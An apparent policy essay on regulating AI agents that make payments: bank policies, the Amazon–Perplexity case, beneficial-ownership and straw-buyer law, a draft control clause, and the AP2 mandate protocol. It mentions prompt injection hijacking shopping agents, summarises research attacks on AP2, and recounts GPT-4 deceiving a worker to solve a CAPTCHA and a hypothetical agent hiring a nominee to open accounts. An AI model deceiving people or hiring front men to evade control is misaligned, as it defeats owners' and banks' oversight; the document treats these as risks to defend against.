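Little is known about what customers did next. In a survey by PYMNTS's research arm, 37% of "AI power users" said that AI was already their main tool for managing finances and banking. These are the keenest users, so the figure shows who has most to lose from a block but is weak evidence about the average customer. The survey doesn't show whether these users stopped using agents, changed banks or found a way around the block.

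The survey also found that consumers want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase, which fits Gartner's survey. If that holds for banking, most customers would lose little under a rule that a person must approve each payment. They would lose much more under Citi's rule, which blocks the agent even when the customer is ready to approve.

Banks can also give outside agents limited access. In August, the German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, Hong reports. Customers could use the assistants to set up savings plans and place trades, but had to approve the trades, and the assistants couldn't make payments or withdraw money. The bank knew which software was connected and had decided in advance what the software could do.

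### The bank regulator's guide

On November 4 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees large national banks, issued a guide to AI for its bank examiners. The guide calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), following an executive order. It is mostly about banks' own use of AI, but it mentions outside agents in connection with planning for failures. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may plan how to detect, contain and recover from a failure, and that the plans may cover "external SI agents that interact through bank channels".

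That wording assumes that outside agents will turn up whatever a bank's policy on them. But the guide sets no enforceable requirements, so banks don't have to admit agents or shut them out. Banks still typically comply closely with such guidance, as Schroeder notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026). Regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, according to Albu, and officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise agents and who is liable when something goes wrong.

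The guide's general approach is more useful to a drafter than its position on outside agents. The OCC (2026) suggests judging an AI system by the consequences if it fails, how much agency people have given it and how closely they oversee it, rather than by its sophistication. A simple rule-based program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. On this view, a ban aimed at advanced AI would not cover some of the software that most needs supervision.

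The guide also defines two forms of oversight. A human "in the loop" reviews and approves an action before it happens, as the shopper with account 1 does. A human "on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Bank of America wants a human in the loop whenever money leaves an account. The OCC would let a bank choose either form for its own systems, depending on what could go wrong, whether the bank could reverse it and how many transactions there are. It would be odd for the law to let a bank's own agent make payments with a human on the loop but forbid a customer's agent to buy $200 of groceries the same way.

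### Whether the user's permission is enough

When a customer gives an agent a login, the customer has authorised its access but the bank has not. US courts have considered the same conflict in a case between Amazon and Perplexity. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity went ahead with its users' permission, and Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal law applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

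On March 9, 2026, Amazon won a preliminary injunction in district court that barred Comet's assistant from users' Amazon accounts. The judge found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation because Amazon had refused it, whether or not the users had agreed, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). About a week later, two appeals judges suspended the order, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

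On August 4 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction, reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The law punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Perplexity's servers sent instructions to the user's computer but never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for shopping with an agent. They did not hold that a user's permission outranks a website's refusal.

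The panel's decision was narrow. Cooley points out that the result might be different for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose provider connects directly to the website. Many agents that use a customer's bank password could fall into that second group. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to let Comet in, and Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where this leaves users, since Amazon might now have claims against them instead of Perplexity. A bank customer could have the same problem, especially if the bank's terms make the customer liable for whatever an agent does.

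On September 10, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court, and by September 21 Amazon had filed an amended complaint and blocked Muse from its store, Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon now says that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts what Perplexity told the appeals court. This could matter a great deal because the ruling depended on how Perplexity's assistant works.

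For now, the user's permission can protect an agent's developer from a hacking claim, at least if the agent runs through the user's own computer. It doesn't require a shop or a bank to let the agent in. The court's reasoning also works best when there is an obvious user, as in accounts 1 and 2, where a court can treat the agent as the shopper's tool and its visit as the shopper's. The reasoning is harder to apply to account 5, where the program may have no user.

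### A right to appoint an agent

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would go much further than the Ninth Circuit. It would give individuals a right to appoint an agent and require large platforms to admit it. Amazon could not then exclude Comet just by banning it in its terms. Whether banks would also have to admit agents would depend on the definition of a large platform, but the principle is the opposite of the one the banks adopted in October. The table compares the Act with a flat ban and with Bank of America's preference for human approval, assuming that each applied to both banks and shops.

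| Account | Flat ban on agents | A person approves each payment | Right to appoint an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Shopper approves every basket | Forbidden | Allowed | Protected |
| 2. Agent buys groceries for up to $200 a week | Forbidden | Forbidden unless the shopper approves each basket | Protected |
| 3. Agent runs a firm's $50,000 account | Forbidden | Forbidden unless the owner approves each payment | Depends on whether the firm's owner counts as an individual |
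| 4. Man paid $300 a month has handed over the login | Forbidden, but hard to detect | Allowed if the man approves whatever appears | Protected if the man formally appoints the agent |
| 5. Only a running program has the wallet's key | Forbidden, with no bank to enforce it | Forbidden, with nobody to approve | No individual to appoint the agent |

A flat ban and a right to delegate conflict for accounts 1 and 2. If the grocery shopper appoints an agent, the bank would have to both refuse it and admit it, so either the ban or the right needs an exception. If the right let banks refuse any agent they saw as a security risk, it would have little effect, because Dimon regards outside agents in general as a security risk and the bank could refuse them all. A regulator could instead list the permitted reasons for refusal, such as failing a security test, but then banks would have to admit any agent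 that passed.

The ban could instead exempt any agent that an identified person has appointed. That would allow the grocery purchases and keep the shopper answerable for them. But the ban would then amount to a liable-principal requirement, which the man in account 4 could satisfy by signing the appointment form. Requiring him to approve every payment wouldn't help much either, since anyone willing to rent out his name for $300 a month would probably press "approve" for the same money.

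## Writing a control test that an owner in name only would fail

A rule needs a control test to catch the man in account 4, meaning legal criteria for deciding whether a person really controls an account. Courts and regulators have spent decades looking for hidden parties behind companies, gun purchases and political donations. But they have nearly always assumed that the hidden party is a human or an organisation, and their methods stop working when it is an AI system.

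### How a bank looks behind a company

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. Its definition of a beneficial owner also covers a natural person on whose behalf someone carries out a transaction. When the customer is a company, a bank should look for the beneficial owner in three steps:

1. Find the people who hold a controlling ownership interest. Countries often set a threshold, such as more than 25% of the shares.
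2. If there are none, or if the bank doubts that they are the real owners, find the people who control the company by other means.
3. If neither step turns up anyone, name the person who holds the position of senior managing official.

AUSTRAC, Australia's financial-crime regulator, gives the example of a company called Greenpath Holdings. Its sole director, John, applies for an account at a branch. The bank records him as the company's authorised agent and traces the shares. A company called Whiteroads controls Greenpath, another called Yellowsteps controls Whiteroads, and Sarah owns 76% of Yellowsteps. The first step therefore leads the bank to Sarah, although she never came to the branch.

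Now suppose Sarah has left every decision to an AI system, and John signs whatever it sends him. The first step still leads to Sarah, and the bank stops there unless it has some reason for doubt. Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner* (2025) discusses a similar case, in which a founder with no technical background has only paid for an AI system's services and has no influence over the company's decisions. It would be unreasonable to call this founder the beneficial owner on grounds of control, but the law might simply treat ownership as enough. Knobel, in *Beneficial ownership definitions*, calls this reliance on shares and voting rights an "ownership bias", because people can control a company without holding any shares.

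The shortcut is useful for deciding whom to sue. It is no use for finding out whether anyone is in charge.

The third step has a different flaw, which is that it always produces a human name, whether or not that human controls anything. Suppose Greenpath and Whiteroads own each other, so no human appears in the chain of ownership. Tax Justice Network points out that such circles have long been easy to set up, and that normally a person still manages the bank accounts and signs the contracts. The bank is supposed to identify that person in the second step. If an AI system makes the decisions instead, the bank finds nobody in that step, because only a natural person counts, and in the third step it records John as the senior manager. A large company with a chief executive and thousands of small shareholders could produce the same kind of entry. Banks could at least record which step produced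 the name and why the earlier ones failed.

### A nominee with no nominator

FATF defines a nominee as an individual or legal person who acts for someone else in a certain capacity in a company, such as director or shareholder. The nominator is the individual, group of individuals or legal person who gives the nominee instructions, directly or indirectly. FATF wants countries to make nominees disclose their status or hold a licence, and it does not consider someone the beneficial owner merely because they hold a position or shares as a nominee.

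These definitions concern companies, so they do not cover a personal account like the man's in account 4. They would apply if he had formed a company and opened the account in its name. If a woman he met online sent him instructions, she would be the nominator and he would be a nominee, so the bank would have to look beyond him for the beneficial owner. If an AI system that nobody directs sent him the same instructions, there would be no nominator, because an AI system is neither an individual nor a legal person. The man would then not be a nominee, and the definition would allow him to be the beneficial owner. Because he owns all the shares, a bank would identify him at the first step and stop there.

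The US Corporate Transparency Act has the same gap. Its definition of a beneficial owner excludes anyone who acts as a nominee for "another individual". A nominee for an AI system is not acting for another individual, so the exclusion does not apply.

Because FATF's definition includes indirect instructions, the gap exists only if no human is behind the AI system. ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of how that could happen. Someone tells an agent to design the most appealing shoe, and the agent decides to sell the shoes to prove their appeal. It then needs a company and a bank account, and it could hire a nominee remotely to open the company in person. The article cites a 2023 report that GPT-4 had got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out software, by claiming to be blind. Hiring a front man would take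 longer but is the same kind of task. However, in *Predictions and facts*, Open Ownership, an organisation that helps governments build ownership registers, said it knew of no AI system that had owned and controlled a company without human involvement.

A drafter can close the gap by adding "or AI system" to the definition of a nominator. The bank would still have no person to find, but the man could no longer qualify as the owner.

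### What is left of the US register

The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, now applies to very few companies. It initially required a wide range of businesses to identify their owners, officers and other people in control to the Treasury. Supporters expected the reports to help investigators uncover shell companies, according to Leddy in *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*.

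The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Millions of Small* (2026) announced a final rule on August 11 that permanently exempts US companies and US persons from beneficial ownership reporting. The Treasury will also delete what US persons have already reported. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that the rule took effect on August 14 and that only certain foreign companies registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction still have to report. These companies have to report only their foreign owners.

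The firm in account 3 would therefore file no report if it is a US company, and neither would a US company that someone set up to hold money for an AI system. Banks have a separate duty to identify the owners of business customers, so a control test would have to build on that. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent justified the exemption by calling the reports a burden on millions of law-abiding owners. A control test for every business account would meet the same complaint, so it should apply only to accounts that an AI system can use.

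### The actual buyer of a gun

US gun law deals more directly with people who lend their names. The main case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Abramski v. United States* (2014). Bruce Abramski, a former police officer, offered to buy a handgun for his uncle because he thought he could get a police discount. The uncle sent him a $400 check with "Glock 19 handgun" on the memo line. Abramski filled out a federal form that asked whether he was the "actual transferee/buyer" and warned that a person buying for someone else was not the actual buyer. He ticked "Yes", passed the background check and later gave his uncle the gun. Federal agents found the receipt while searching Abramski's home over a different crime.

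Abramski argued that his answer made no legal difference because the law regulates sales to a "person" and he was the person in the shop, and because his uncle could have bought the gun legally. The court rejected both arguments and upheld his conviction five to four, according to SCOTUSblog's *Abramski v. United States*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the statute "looks through the straw to the actual buyer". Otherwise the dealer would check the wrong person, and anyone who wanted an untraceable gun could hire a stranger to buy it.

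The same reasoning applies to account 4. The bank checked the man's documents, but the check was worthless because someone or something else decides the payments.

But Kagan had two people to choose between, the man at the counter and the man who paid for the gun and was always going to get it. If an AI system had sent Abramski the $400, he would have been the only person she could choose. The form asks whether the buyer is acting for "another person", so he could have answered that he was the actual buyer without obviously lying. A court that looked for a person behind him would have found nobody, and might well have treated him as the actual buyer.

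Justice Antonin Scalia would have treated the person at the counter as the buyer, whoever the purchase was for. In his dissent (U.S. Supreme Court, 2014), he wrote that if he gave his son $10 to buy milk and eggs, nobody would say that the store had sold them to Scalia. He also listed cases in which the government itself treats the person at the counter as the buyer: someone who buys a gun as a gift, to resell it, or as a raffle prize. He suggested that Congress may have wanted a rule that "would be easy to understand and to administer". When asked about harder cases, the government's lawyer could only reply that they would depend on whether the purchase was on behalf of someone else.

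Scalia's complaint applies to any control test that only tells a court to decide who is "really" in control. Shoppers and banks need to know the answer before anyone sues. Four justices would not interpret "person" to include a hidden human, so a drafter should not rely on a court to infer that a rule covers a hidden AI system.

Prosecutors in the case needed a clear question, a false answer and some evidence, such as the check. They did not have to show that the uncle was dangerous or that the gun had done any harm. A bank could likewise ask each customer whether an AI system will choose payments from the account, and whether anyone is paying the customer for the use of their name. However, the gun form covers only the moment of purchase. The man in account 4 could open an account honestly and rent out the login six months later, so the bank would have to repeat the questions and the duty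 would have to last as long as the account.

### Donations in another person's name

Federal law on political donations punishes the person who lends the name as well as the hidden donor. The U.S. Code's *Contributions in name of another prohibited* (2014) bars a person from contributing in another person's name and from "knowingly" permitting "his name to be used" for such a contribution. In the usual schemes, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Contributions in the Name of Another are Strictly Prohibited* (2014), a donor who has reached the legal limit gives a friend money to donate, or a company pays its employees bonuses and tells them to pass the money on to a candidate. Both can lead to large civil penalties and jail.

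The ban on lending one's name is the part of the statute worth copying, because the man in account 4 is much easier to find than whatever is behind him. But the statute again uses the word "person" throughout. If an AI system supplied the money, a defendant could argue that no other person had made the contribution, so he had not lent his name to one. The corresponding clause for bank accounts should forbid lending a name to "anyone or anything".

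### Five questions with checkable answers

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) suggests "Know Your Agent" checks that cover part of what a control test needs. A firm records who operates an agent, which legal person stands behind it, how much it may transfer, who can pause it and how to revoke its authority. The man in account 4 could fill in most of that form with his own name, so a control test must also require evidence that he does what he is listed as doing.

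**Who set the purpose?** The owner of account 3 should be able to show the instructions she gave her agent, dated before the payments. The man in account 4 has none, although he could forge some. The payments also have to fit the purpose. Whoever asked for an appealing shoe set a purpose, but it does not cover payments to run a shoe shop.

An investigator can test whether the named owner knows what the account does by asking what last month's largest payments were and what they were for. A poor answer proves little on its own because honest people forget, but an owner who cannot name a single supplier probably isn't running a business.

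A person who controls an account must be able to stop the agent in practice. A legal right to close the account isn't enough if the person has lost the login or doesn't know what software is connected. A bank can test this by asking the customer to suspend the agent and timing how long it takes.

**Who gains?** Tax Justice Network wants the definition of a beneficial owner to include any human who benefits from an AI-controlled company, as Colombia's already does for people with a right to dividends. It expects humans to try to collect the profits as long as they are the ones using AI. That definition should help when a person is hiding behind an AI system. But the man in account 4 also benefits, by $300 a month, so a bank that looked for *any* benefit could name him as the owner and look no further. If the AI system spends the rest on its own servers, nobody else gains except the company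 that rents them out. A control test should treat gain as evidence but not require it, since a charity's treasurer controls money without profiting from it.

**Who could refuse an instruction?** The shopper with account 1 can reject a basket and lose only the groceries, while the man with account 4 would lose his $300 if he refused an instruction. This is the best question for exposing a nominal owner because it is about his arrangement with whoever pays him, which he can't change by learning the right answers. It is also the hardest to check because the arrangement is not in the bank's records.

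### A draft clause

A clause built on these questions might read:

1. No one may let an AI system choose payments from an account unless at least one person controls the account.
2. A person controls an account only if that person:
   - (a) set or approved the purpose for which the AI system uses it
   - (b) reviews the payments at least every 90 days, and each time the system has spent another $10,000, using records that the system did not write
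   - (c) can stop the system's payments within a day, without help from the system
   - (d) is free to refuse any payment, and would lose no fee or other reward for refusing.
3. Several people may meet conditions (a) to (c) between them, but each must meet (d).
4. If a person receives only a fixed fee for the use of a name or login, a court shall presume that the person does not control the account.
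5. No one may knowingly hold an account in their own name for anyone or anything else that controls it, without telling the bank.
6. This section does not apply to software that only makes payments whose recipients and amounts a person has fixed, directly or by a formula.

Paragraph 5 covers the version of account 4 in which a hidden person directs the AI system. Paragraph 1 allows that account because someone controls it, but the man has still deceived the bank. The numbers are placeholders, though $10,000 is also the amount above which US money services businesses must report a cash transaction, as Mao and colleagues note.

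| Account | Set the purpose? | Reviews the payments? | Can stop them? | Free to refuse? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Shopper approves every basket | Yes | Yes, each one | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| 2. Agent buys groceries for up to $200 a week | Yes | Yes, with a look at the statement every 90 days | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| 3. Agent runs a firm's $50,000 account | Yes | Not if the agent writes the monthly summary | Yes | Yes | Allowed if the owner checks the bank's records |
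| 4. Man paid $300 a month has handed over the login | No | No | Probably, by phoning the bank | No | Forbidden |
| 5. Only a running program has the wallet's key | Perhaps, at the start | Nobody has to | Nobody identified | Nobody identified | Forbidden |

Account 5 is not clear-cut, because the person who started the program could meet all four conditions without being able to move any money. This would happen if they still ran the computer the program is on, read the wallet's payments on the public blockchain and could switch the program off. This result seems right, because somebody is able and ready to stop the program. That would no longer be true if the program moved to a server that it rented for itself.

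### How much inattention to allow

The owner of account 3 meets every condition except perhaps the review. She set the purpose, can cancel the login and keeps the profits. How often she has to review the account depends on how fast the agent spends. If it spends $3,000 a month, she has to review it every 90 days, and she already looks every month. If it spends all $50,000 in a month, she needs five reviews that month. The grocery agent can spend at most about $2,600 in 90 days, so the shopper needs to review it only once a quarter. A company that spends $10 million a day would need a thousand reviews a day, which is unworkable, so for large accounts a regulator would have to set the amount as a share of normal spending.

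States already test for inattention under unclaimed-property law, which lets them take over accounts whose owners seem to have forgotten them. Arizona presumes a bank deposit abandoned three years after it matures or after the owner last showed an interest in it, whichever comes first, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Three years is far too long to wait when an agent could empty an account in an afternoon. The statutes are more helpful on what counts as interest. Under Delaware's version, also reproduced by Counsel Stack, activity that the owner directs counts, including looking up information about the account, but an automatic loan that keeps an insurance policy going does not.

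An agent with the customer's login could defeat both kinds of rule. It could open the statement every 90 days and tick a box, and the bank would record a review. It could keep a dead customer's account active for years. The review therefore has to use something the agent doesn't have, such as the fingerprint or face scan that Link requires before it approves a purchase. The bank could then show the owner the largest new payees and ask her to confirm them.

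None of this guarantees that she will think about what she sees. UK law on automated decisions has the same difficulty. Under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a part of the Data Protection Act that Parliament has since rewritten, a decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the Act, reported evidence in its *ADM impact assessment* (May 2026) that organisations apply this phrase inconsistently. A requirement to open a statement by a certain date is cruder, but everyone can tell whether an owner has complied.

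A fair objection to requiring reviews is that a firm's owner may legally, if unwisely, leave the money to a human bookkeeper and not look for a year. One answer is that a bookkeeper can refuse a suspicious payment and a court can question them afterwards. But if the owner of account 3 is risking only her own money, punishing her for inattention would be harsh. The law could have the bank suspend the agent's access until she completes the review, and keep criminal penalties for people who lend their names or lie to the bank. Suspension would also cover cases where an owner falls ill or dies while an agent is running.

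### When the test is too strict

The simplest way to make the test stricter is to require a person to judge each payment before it goes out. The UK rules on automated decisions take roughly this approach. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* advises employers that a human must be able to influence a decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. That suits a job application, where the decision could harm someone who had no say in it. Requiring the same for account 2 would have the same drawback as Bank of America's preference for human approval.

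It would also catch software that nobody worries about. A payroll program may pay 400 people a month without a manager looking at each amount. Paragraph 6 exempts it because people have fixed the salaries and the formula for overtime. Tax Justice Network similarly says that a human who sets a program to buy gold below one price and sell it above another still controls the decisions. The clause requires a *person* to have fixed the amounts because an AI system could write new formulas every morning for a simple program to carry out.

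Automated trading fits the exemption less well. A fund's software may choose thousands of trades a day in ways that its developers can't fully predict, and it would spend another $10,000 within seconds. The fund has risk limits, staff who watch the totals and a way to halt trading, so it supervises its software more than most shoppers supervise their agents. The clause should let a regulated firm meet the review condition by monitoring totals and limits. Otherwise, it would shut down a business that has used such software for years.

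A strict test could catch accounts that no AI system uses. A law that presumed AI control whenever no person had looked at an account for 90 days would cover a savings account that a grandmother opened for a child and forgot. The bank adds interest and renews the deposit, so money moves without anyone deciding anything. Paragraph 1 avoids this problem by applying only if an AI system chooses payments. The savings account deserves attention once an agent starts to use it.

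### When the test is too loose

If a legislature simplified the test to condition (c) alone, that a person can stop the payments, the man in account 4 would pass. His documents are genuine and the account is in his name, so he can phone the bank, answer the security questions and have it frozen. But he has no reason to, because he doesn't know what the AI system is doing and would lose $300 a month by calling. The control clause requires a person to be "able and ready to stop it", and a test of ability alone leaves out readiness.

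Adding only the question of who set the purpose would not help much, because the man could sign instructions that the AI system had written for him. The reviews would take him more effort and the rule about fees would require him to lie, but he could still scan his face every 90 days, confirm the payees and tell the bank that nobody pays him. If he read the statements carefully and was willing to freeze the account over a bad payment, whatever the consequences for him, he would be supervising the AI system. The account would then no longer be AI-controlled, although his fee would still count against him. More probably, he would confirm everything without reading it. To prove that, an investigator would need the messages he received or a record of the $300.

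## Checking at the moment of payment that a person delegated it

The control test relies on evidence that an owner would have to produce later, such as dated instructions to the agent. If every payment came with a signed mandate, the bank could check for and decline any payment that went beyond what the owner had authorised. Investigators would also have a dated record that nobody could alter without invalidating the signature.

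The main open standard for mandates is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Mandate*). Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys.

### From an approved limit to a paid basket

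A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the secret key signs a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether that secret key was used to sign it and whether the text has changed since.

AP2 divides a purchase between two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers what it may pay and goes to the credential provider, a company such as a digital wallet that holds the user's payment details. An open mandate contains limits but no particular basket, while a closed mandate applies to one basket only. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a purchase for the shopper with account 2 would go like this:

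1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. A trusted screen shows both drafts to the shopper, who approves them with, for example, a fingerprint. The screen must run on ordinary code with no language model involved.
3. A key signs the open mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. The shopper can now put her phone away.
4. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs the final list of goods and prices.
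5. The agent signs a closed version of each mandate with its own key. Both contain a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the basket the shop signed, so they don't fit any other basket.
6. The credential provider checks the signatures and compares the payment with the shopper's limits, as does the card network if one is involved. If everything fits, the provider releases a payment token for this purchase.
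7. The shop checks that the basket is the one it signed and that it meets the limits in the checkout mandate. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket.
8. The shop and its processor return signed receipts.

With account 1, the shopper sees the finished basket on the trusted screen and approves the closed mandates directly.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which instructions in text that an agent reads, such as a product description, hijack the agent. They therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker and rely on the limits to cap the damage. A hijacked grocery agent could waste the shopper's $200, but it shouldn't be able to spend more.

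### The $200 budget in practice

AP2 lets a user set a total budget for a payment mandate. The checker adds the price of each new basket to what the agent has already spent under that mandate, and the basket fails if the total exceeds the budget. With a $200 budget, a first basket of $180 passes, but a second of $60 fails because it would bring the total to $240.

However, the budget covers the whole life of the mandate and never refills, so a week later the agent still has only $20 to spend. AP2 also has a "weekly" setting for reusing a mandate, but this only sets the minimum time between payments. The table shows what happens with three combinations of settings.

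| Payment mandate | $180 on Monday | $60 on Thursday | $150 the next Tuesday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200 budget, reuse on demand, valid for a month | Passes | Fails, total would be $240 | Fails, total would be $330 |
| $200 maximum per payment, weekly reuse | Passes | Fails, too soon | Passes |
| $200 budget, reuse on demand, new mandate every Monday | Passes | Fails, total would be $240 | Passes under the new mandate |

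The weekly setting would block even a $5 purchase of forgotten milk on Thursday. Only the last combination does what the shopper wants, and it needs a new mandate every week. She could sign 13 at once, each with its own dates, to cover a quarter of a year. AP2 also lets companies define new kinds of limit, such as a budget that refills. But a checker must treat any limit it doesn't recognise as failed, so the new limit would work only where companies had adopted it.

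The shopper can't restrict the agent to food either. AP2 can limit a mandate to certain shops, or to listed products in exact quantities, but not to a category of goods. Unless she lists every item, the mandate will let the agent buy anything the supermarket sells.

AP2 requires someone to keep the running total but doesn't specify who. The shop is a poor candidate because the budget is in the payment mandate, which goes to other companies. The credential provider is the natural choice because it checks the budget before it releases a token. But if the mandate allows cards from two providers, each may know only about its own payments, and the $180 and $60 baskets could both pass. The agent receives all the receipts and could add them up, but the budget is there to restrain the agent. A regulation could solve this by allowing only one credential provider per mandate and making it responsible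 for the total. A virtual card with a spending cap, like those from Stripe, avoids the problem because one issuer sees every payment.

The documentation is also inconsistent about units. Payments are in cents, but the sample budget appears to be in dollars. A program that misread the unit could treat a $200 budget as $2 or $20,000.

Stopping the agent is harder than it should be. AP2 recommends that the agent offer its user a way to manage active mandates, but it doesn't define a way to cancel one without the agent's cooperation. The draft clause requires that a person who controls an account be able to stop payments "without help from the system". To do that, the shopper would have to ask her card issuer or credential provider to block them.

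### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on an open mandate proves that its limits were signed with a particular key and have not been changed since. The key may belong to the user or to the company that provides the agent, depending on how the companies have set up AP2. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes both arrangements. In the first, the user holds a digital credential from an issuer that the shop trusts, and the mandate is signed with the user's key. In the second, the company that provides the agent obtains the user's consent and then signs with its own key. The shop then has to trust that company, which may also have supplied the trusted screen.

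Neither kind of signature proves that the shopper read the limits. A signature from her own key doesn't prove that she still has it, because she could have given her phone and passcode to someone else. It also doesn't show whether she was free to refuse.

The man in account 4 can therefore produce valid mandates. He passes the credential issuer's checks with his own documents. Each month the AI system drafts an open mandate, and he approves it with his fingerprint in return for his $300. AP2 has the agent draft the mandate in every case, so it wouldn't look odd that the AI system wrote its own limits. The shop, the card network and the credential provider would all find that the payments fit the mandate.

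Mandates are more useful to an honest owner. The owner of account 3 could sign a budget and a list of suppliers, which would help her show that she had set the agent's purpose before it spent anything. The mandate's expiry date could also enforce the reviews that the draft clause requires. AP2 recommends that a mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task, but it sets no maximum. If a law set a maximum of 90 days, an agent whose owner had died or lost interest would run out of authority within that time.

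### What security researchers have found

Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight of them as high-risk in at least one type of set-up. They could find no complete public deployment, so they built their own test system and demonstrated attacks that cover all eight. AP2 protects a mandate after someone has signed it, but not the product data and messages that shaped it beforehand. An attacker who feeds an agent false information may get a genuine signature on a purchase the user never wanted.

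*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 14 vulnerabilities of a more ordinary kind in AP2 0.2. Most are bugs in the sample code, which a bank would hopefully not use unchanged. Three are gaps in the specification itself, which matter more because every developer who follows it may reproduce them. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) examined how an attacker could reuse a mandate under the first version of AP2, and version 0.2 added defences against this.

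Cryptocurrency payments have a further problem, which *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calls the authority gap. When someone pays by card with a limited token, the card issuer checks the shop, the amount and the expiry date before any money moves. A blockchain has no issuer, and the currency's program checks only the details that the wallet signed, so any other limit in the mandate depends on the honesty of whoever handles the payment.

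A study by You and colleagues sampled 26,653 payments in the digital dollar USDC on Base, a blockchain network run by Coinbase. Anyone who got hold of a payment's signature could have submitted that payment in 98.7% of cases. The signature fixes the recipient and the amount, so a thief could not redirect the money. But it usually doesn't identify the order, so a seller could count the payment towards a different order at the same price. The researchers also built a version in which the blockchain enforces the whole mandate. It rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in their tests and cost 25% more in processing fees than a simpler transfer that only the recipient can submit.

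*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) proposes judging any such scheme by what a signed payment lets other people do, rather than by what it displays. It concludes that a wallet's signature can match a mandate only if the signature limits the recipient, the total amount and the time of payment. A regulation could require these three limits without naming any technology.

This research mostly assumes that the user wants protection, although Aviv and colleagues also consider dishonest users, such as a customer who approves a purchase and later denies it. The man in account 4 instead claims to have made decisions that he never made, and fixing every bug in AP2 would not expose him.

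### What the other schemes prove

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, is the closest to AP2 and has also gone to the FIDO Alliance. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that coordinates a user's permission and Verifiable Intent as the evidence of that permission. Verifiable Intent links the user to a key, often stored on their device, and records the limits they set. Shops, card networks and card issuers can each check the part that concerns them. Verifiable Intent mainly proves consent, and it has the same weakness as any other signature.

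Birch (2026) explains in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk prepared for Nordic merchants, that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops tell verified agents from other automated traffic. The protocol mainly proves the agent's identity, so a shop may know which agent has arrived without knowing what the customer told it to buy.

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol gives the agent a payment token with limits. You et al. explain that the issuer of such a token checks the shop, the amount and the expiry date. These checks prove only that spending is capped. For account 2, a cap may be all the shopper needs, since she mostly wants to be sure she can't lose more than $200.

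| Scheme | What it mainly proves | Use in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AP2 | A key approved limits and the basket fits them | Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment by August |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | The user's consent | Unclear, though Mastercard's wider agent service is live |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's identity | Visa has live agent payments in Europe |
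| OpenAI and Stripe's payment token | A spending cap | Stripe issues similar tokens through Link |

The card networks are well ahead of AP2 in practice. In July, Visa announced live agent payments in Europe with more than 30 card issuers and merchants, Birch reports. Mastercard says all its European issuers can now handle payments through Agent Pay, its service for registered agents. Neither announcement shows how many people pay this way, or how many of the payments include proof of what the customer authorised.

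Probably few companies check at the moment of payment that a person delegated it. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that shops, issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange the information needed for this check. EMVCo, the technical body behind the standards for chip cards, has published a draft framework for exchanging it and is still collecting comments.

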